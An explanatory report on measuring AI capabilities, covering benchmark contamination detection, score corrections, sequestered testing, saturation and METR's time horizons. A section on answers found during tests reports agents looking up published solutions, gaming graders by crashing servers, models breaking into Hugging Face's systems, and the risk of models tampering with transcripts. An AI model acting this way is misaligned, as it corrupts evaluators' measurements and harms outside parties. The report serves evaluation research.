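Dataset inference did well on the Pythia models, with 28 of 32 correct, because the researchers had unseen comparison texts from the same source. On the OLMo 2 models it got 12 of 18 challenges right, fewer than the 15 that a detector would have got by always answering "no". It wrongly flagged the training portions of MMLU and the reading test DROP as part of the models' training data. The comparison items came from the same benchmarks' test portions, which may differ in difficulty or style, and the method can't distinguish such differences from memorisation.

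A variant called post-hoc dataset inference has a small language model write the comparison text. Benchmarks are too small to train that model well, so its text was easy to distinguish from real text even when the audited model had memorised nothing. When the small model had far more training data, the method was right in 23 of 32 cases, up from 12.

The third detector, CoDeC, shows the model another item from the same dataset before each test item. This usually helps a model that is unfamiliar with the dataset but does little for one that is familiar with it. CoDeC could roughly separate familiar datasets from unfamiliar ones, but it flagged both the training and test texts of the Pythia models. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, and careful tuning might improve all three detectors. For now, they consider open records of the training data the best evidence that a benchmark is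 uncontaminated.

Translation can hide contamination from these tests. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions, then tested them on the English originals. With all the translations in the training data, Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1%. Gemma and Qwen gained 6 and 3 points. A standard likelihood test on the English text did no better than chance for any of the models, and a test that has the model guess hidden answer options gave a clear signal mainly for Llama. The comparison models had seen no Arabic questions, so part of the gain may come from extra practice with this kind of question. The experiment also used a high concentration of test questions, so it shows that such contamination is possible but not how common it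 is.

Abbas and colleagues suggest checking whether a model gives the same answers in several languages. Agreement generally rose with exposure, but a model that is good at the subject would also answer consistently, and Mistral's agreement changed little despite its large gain.

### Old items against new

Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on items written before and after its training. Suppose a model gets 85% on 500 old, public items and 77% on 500 new ones by the same writers. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 12.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have seen the old items in training, but the same gap could also arise because the new items are harder.

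One can separate the two explanations by testing another model that finished training before the old items came out. If that model falls from 70% to 64%, then 6 of the 8 points look like a difference in difficulty, and the other 2 are well within the margin of error. Alternatively, the writers could produce all 1,000 items together and publish a random half, so that only chance could make one half harder. But training on the published half may also raise the score on the secret half, as it did on MuSR, and the gap would then understate the contamination.

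Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used a second benchmark to adjust for ability. They predicted scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from scores on MATH-500, then tested whether models released after the competition beat the prediction by more than earlier ones. Across 90 results, the later models did so slightly, but chance alone would produce a shift that large about 15% of the time. The test doesn't rule out modest contamination, and it would miss contamination that raised both scores, which is possible because every model in the sample came out after MATH-500.

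### Correcting a score

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose to estimate what a contaminated model would have scored without the contamination. The developer deliberately adds some test items to the training data, a known number of times each, and keeps others out. Comparing the model's word probabilities on the two groups shows what memorisation looks like in that particular model. The developer can then estimate, for every other item, the probability m that the model memorised it. A second language model helps to estimate the probability c that the tested model would have got the item right anyway. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is

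(1/n) Σ [ m·c + (1 − m)·y ].

If the model almost certainly memorised an item (m = 0.9) and would otherwise have had a 40% chance of solving it, a correct answer counts as 0.46 instead of 1. A simpler correction uses only m and gives less weight to items the model is more likely to have memorised.

To test the corrections, the researchers used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that had the same training, except that one of each pair had also been trained on test items up to 256 times. They took the other model's score as the true score. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, on simulated MMLU tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated.

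| Contaminated items | No correction | Less weight on memorised items | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, seen once | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, seen 16 times | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, seen 64 or 256 times | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, seen 64 or 256 times | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, seen 64 or 256 times | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, seen 64 or 256 times | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction works very well when contamination is heavy and affects items at random. When only easy items had leaked, it increased the error from half a point to 11 points, because the model would have solved most of those items anyway. A developer would have to check whether the items that look memorised are unusually easy before trusting the corrected score.

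Calibrating m took only about ten added items, and ordinary Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as test questions. On heavily contaminated MMLU, the simpler correction calibrated on Wikipedia cut the error from 13.1 points to 5.5. Estimating c took several hundred items the model had not seen. The method assumes that memorised items leave a trace in the word probabilities, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on exact copies. Their best estimate of m used the same likelihood measure that failed to detect Arabic translations in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, so it might also miss translated items.

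Only the developer can add items to the training data, and must do so before anyone knows whether the correction will lower its model's score. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers release the added items so auditors can run their own analyses, though auditors would still need the model's word probabilities.

### Fresh items and secret items

Preventing contamination avoids some of these difficulties. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites the example of LiveBench, which takes its questions from recent sources and scores models' responses against objective answers. New questions can't have been in older training data, but the benchmark's makers have to keep writing them, and a change in the score between editions may reflect a change in difficulty. New questions that follow an old pattern are also still vulnerable to contamination.

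Secret test questions stay useful for longer, but other researchers can't look for mistakes in the answer key or judge whether the questions measure what their makers say they do. When the model runs on its developer's servers, the questions have to be sent there, so secrecy depends partly on the developer. Openness has also helped to uncover contamination. The SWE-bench leaderboard publishes logs of each submission, so when users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's version history, outsiders could measure how much this had affected the results. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest secret.

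In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched its own programme for testing models on sequestered data, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data owners submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and developers volunteer models for testing. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers get a neutral comparison, and data owners learn how well models perform their task without releasing the data. NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

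The programme is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three image tasks: reading measurements of quantum dots (641 trials), checking genetic variants (10,000) and spotting public-safety events in video frames (3,000). In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* showed scores for only one example model. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. Sequestering the test data also doesn't prevent a model from training on the source documents. If the genomes behind the genetics task are public, for example, a model may have learned about those variants elsewhere.

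### Answers found during the test

NIST calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. For example, an agent working on an old bug can sometimes look up the later fix, which a programmer facing a new bug couldn't do. In late 2025 CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, searched its past logs for such cases, using language models to flag them and people to confirm them. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes how GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, found published solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded newer versions of the code it was supposed to repair. Blocking the internet would not have stopped every case, because agents also found a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration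 file.

Successful cases were rare. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found them in 0.3% of logs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The search may have missed some cases, so these figures are lower bounds, and they come from models now more than a year old. Agents also gamed the grader, for instance by crashing a server with a flood of data when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. CAISI counts such cases separately because the agent learned nothing about the answer and the remedy is a better scoring system.

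The makers of a benchmark can't certify in advance that agents won't find the answers, because that depends on the model, the harness and the permissions in each run. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and noticed the difference only when it read their transcripts. So the same benchmark could be contaminated in one laboratory's run but not in another's. Angulo and colleagues conclude that whoever publishes a score should state what the model could access during that run and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts. They don't consider it a safeguard to tell the model not to look for answers, since that works only if the model complies.

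CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. Tighter limits may make a model look less capable than it is, because a real attacker has the internet. Isolation may also fail. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

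A model that can escape its test environment might also tamper with the transcript, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to monitor the environment's boundary separately. In their sample record, the evaluator switched off the network and read the transcripts but did not monitor the boundary. Under their rules, the entry for whether the model obtained answers during the test should therefore be "unknown".

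## What can a test still measure when the best models pass nearly all of it?

Even a test with no leaks stops being useful once the best models pass nearly every item. This is saturation, and it can arrive quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

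### Why near-perfect scores carry little information

Item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, makes the problem precise. Its simplest version, the Rasch formula, gives each AI model an ability a and each item a difficulty d. The chance p that the model passes the item then follows from

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − d.

If a model passes an item with probability p, a small rise in its ability raises its expected score on the item by p(1 − p) times that rise. The variance of the score is also p(1 − p). The item's information about ability is the square of the multiplier divided by the variance, which is again p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an item the model passes half the time and 0.029 for one it passes 97% of the time, so an evaluator would need about 860 items of the second kind to match the precision of 100 of the first.

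The error bar on a percentage score narrows near the ceiling, which hides how much more ability each point represents there. Under the Rasch formula, going from 97% to 98.5% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 67%. On 500 equally hard items, the first gain adds 7 or 8 correct answers and the second adds 85.

A model that solves 41 of 42 problems scores 97.6%. If that was the count on Tier 4, the Wilson interval for the true success rate runs from 88% to 99.6%, so the failure rate could be as high as one in eight or as low as about one in 240. For a model that solved 21 of the 42, the failure rate would lie between 36% and 64%.

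Tests are just as uninformative when almost every model fails almost everything. A middling average doesn't guarantee that a test can tell models apart either. If half the items are trivial and the other half impossible, every model scores 50%.

Errors in the answer key also matter more when scores are near the ceiling. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 of 100 items. A model that can solve half the items loses about one point. A model that can solve 99% of them scores about 97%, and two of its three recorded failures are mistakes in the key. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) estimated that measuring how long a task models can do with 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks containing errors.

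### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure is meant to have a much higher ceiling than an ordinary benchmark. It uses tasks that range from seconds to more than a day of human work, and reports the length at which a model starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

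p = 1 / ( 1 + (t / h)^β ).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less time. Success rates also vary among tasks of about that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

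By the end of 2025, METR's suite was running short of tasks that the best models failed. In January 2026, METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval for the time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The new mix of tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

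This helped only briefly. By early March, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software tasks in the suite that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

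The upper bound is so loose because only failures on long tasks can lower it, and there were few of them. METR computes the interval by redrawing the tasks at random thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. In some draws, most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed drop out, and the curve then crosses 50% far beyond the length of the longest task in the suite, about 30 hours. The lower bound is more precise because it depends on many medium-length tasks.

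The curve is also shallow. METR estimates the same model's 80% horizon at only about 70 minutes. With that slope, the model's 50% horizon would be about 24 hours if its real success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, and about 6 hours if it were 40%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Checks on the method

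In March 2026, METR examined how much its own choices affect its time-horizon estimates. It had just corrected a fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to METR's choices because that model was closest to the limit of what the task suite can measure.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
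| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, oddly, the model has a better record but a shorter horizon. The logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few careless failures make the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

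Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop on private tasks comes from four machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Contamination is a plausible explanation, because the public tasks have published solutions. However, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the four tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong on optimisation tasks of this kind. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by 5–10%. METR's author suspects that the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the horizon.

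METR was more worried about noise in the human times. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated times fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR couldn't remove the noise, so it added more, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon without noise. This procedure is fragile, and METR could not rule out a correction anywhere from 0 to 60%. Nearly all these results stay inside the published interval, though the last row of the table is at its lower edge.

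Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the use of human time as a unit of difficulty. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, estimating each task's difficulty for AI instead of assuming that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight-line version did on all 12 of the scores they used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2–15 minutes.

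Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the chart seems to track ability on this suite well, even where the hours are misleading. This may change, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the horizon.

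The trend in time horizons has been more stable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them.

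The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratios between horizons stay the same. Only an error factor that varies with task length can change the doubling time. Suppose horizons appear to grow from 1 hour to 16 in sixteen months, doubling every four. If the longest tasks really take half as long as recorded, the growth is from 1 hour to 8, and the doubling time is 5.3 months. METR could have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. There may be others, because few long tasks have measured times.

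### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That pace is close to METR's earlier estimates and amounts to about tenfold growth in a year.

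Models did worse where the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models have improved on the first task, and METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

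The update's full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tasks are long. The other is that no program can check whether a research idea is good, so people have to grade it, and a grade of "borderline" can't be converted into a pass rate or a number of hours. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Automatic checking also biases the tests that use it. Developers can train models by rewarding answers that a program can recognise as correct, and this has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. As METR noted in January, any task that a program can grade could also serve as training material. This makes it hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overstate how well models do real work.

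### Longer tasks, linked benchmarks and paid work

Adding longer tasks keeps the time horizon's main advantage, a unit that people understand, but the human baselines take a lot of work. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks of 80 hours takes 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six person-years, not counting failed attempts. If horizons grow tenfold a year, the new tasks stay useful for only a few months. Estimating the human times takes less work but brings back the noise that METR could not remove.

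Very long tasks may also be collections of shorter ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up. Cotra argues that most software projects lasting many months can partly be split up too, so a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. A colleague has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team of people would need. There is also no agreement on how much help a manager should give a model during a year-long task, since none of METR's tasks involved working with a person.

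Another response, which doesn't require timing people, is to combine tests that already exist. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on one scale, so old results stay useful. It estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that took several of them. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one. Under the Rasch formula, the new test is 3.6 units harder. A stronger model that scores 60% on the new test should then score about 98% on the old one. The evaluator can infer this from the new test, where the model's score is in the informative middle of the range.

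The link assumes that ability is a single quantity, so a model that trained heavily for one of the linking tests will distort the scale. The results also depend on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the index has no outside unit, so a gain of five points has no obvious meaning.

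Converting index scores into hours can produce large errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The choice of curve changed METR's own 80% horizons by at most a factor of two, so it is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The messiness of work inside the companies probably explains more. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

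*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The model that had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 therefore still failed about four in five of these projects. The top scores have also moved from the uninformative bottom of the range to the middle, where the index separates the leading models well.

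It has different sources of error. Its scores depend on judges deciding whether a finished project is good enough, and Anthropic's result also depends on the effort setting it chose. Freelance projects cover only some kinds of work, and their prices can't simply be used to measure difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a task's price did not correlate with a model's success, and METR's author could not explain why. The standard is also fixed at one professional's work, so once models routinely match it, judges will have to compare the models' results with each other.
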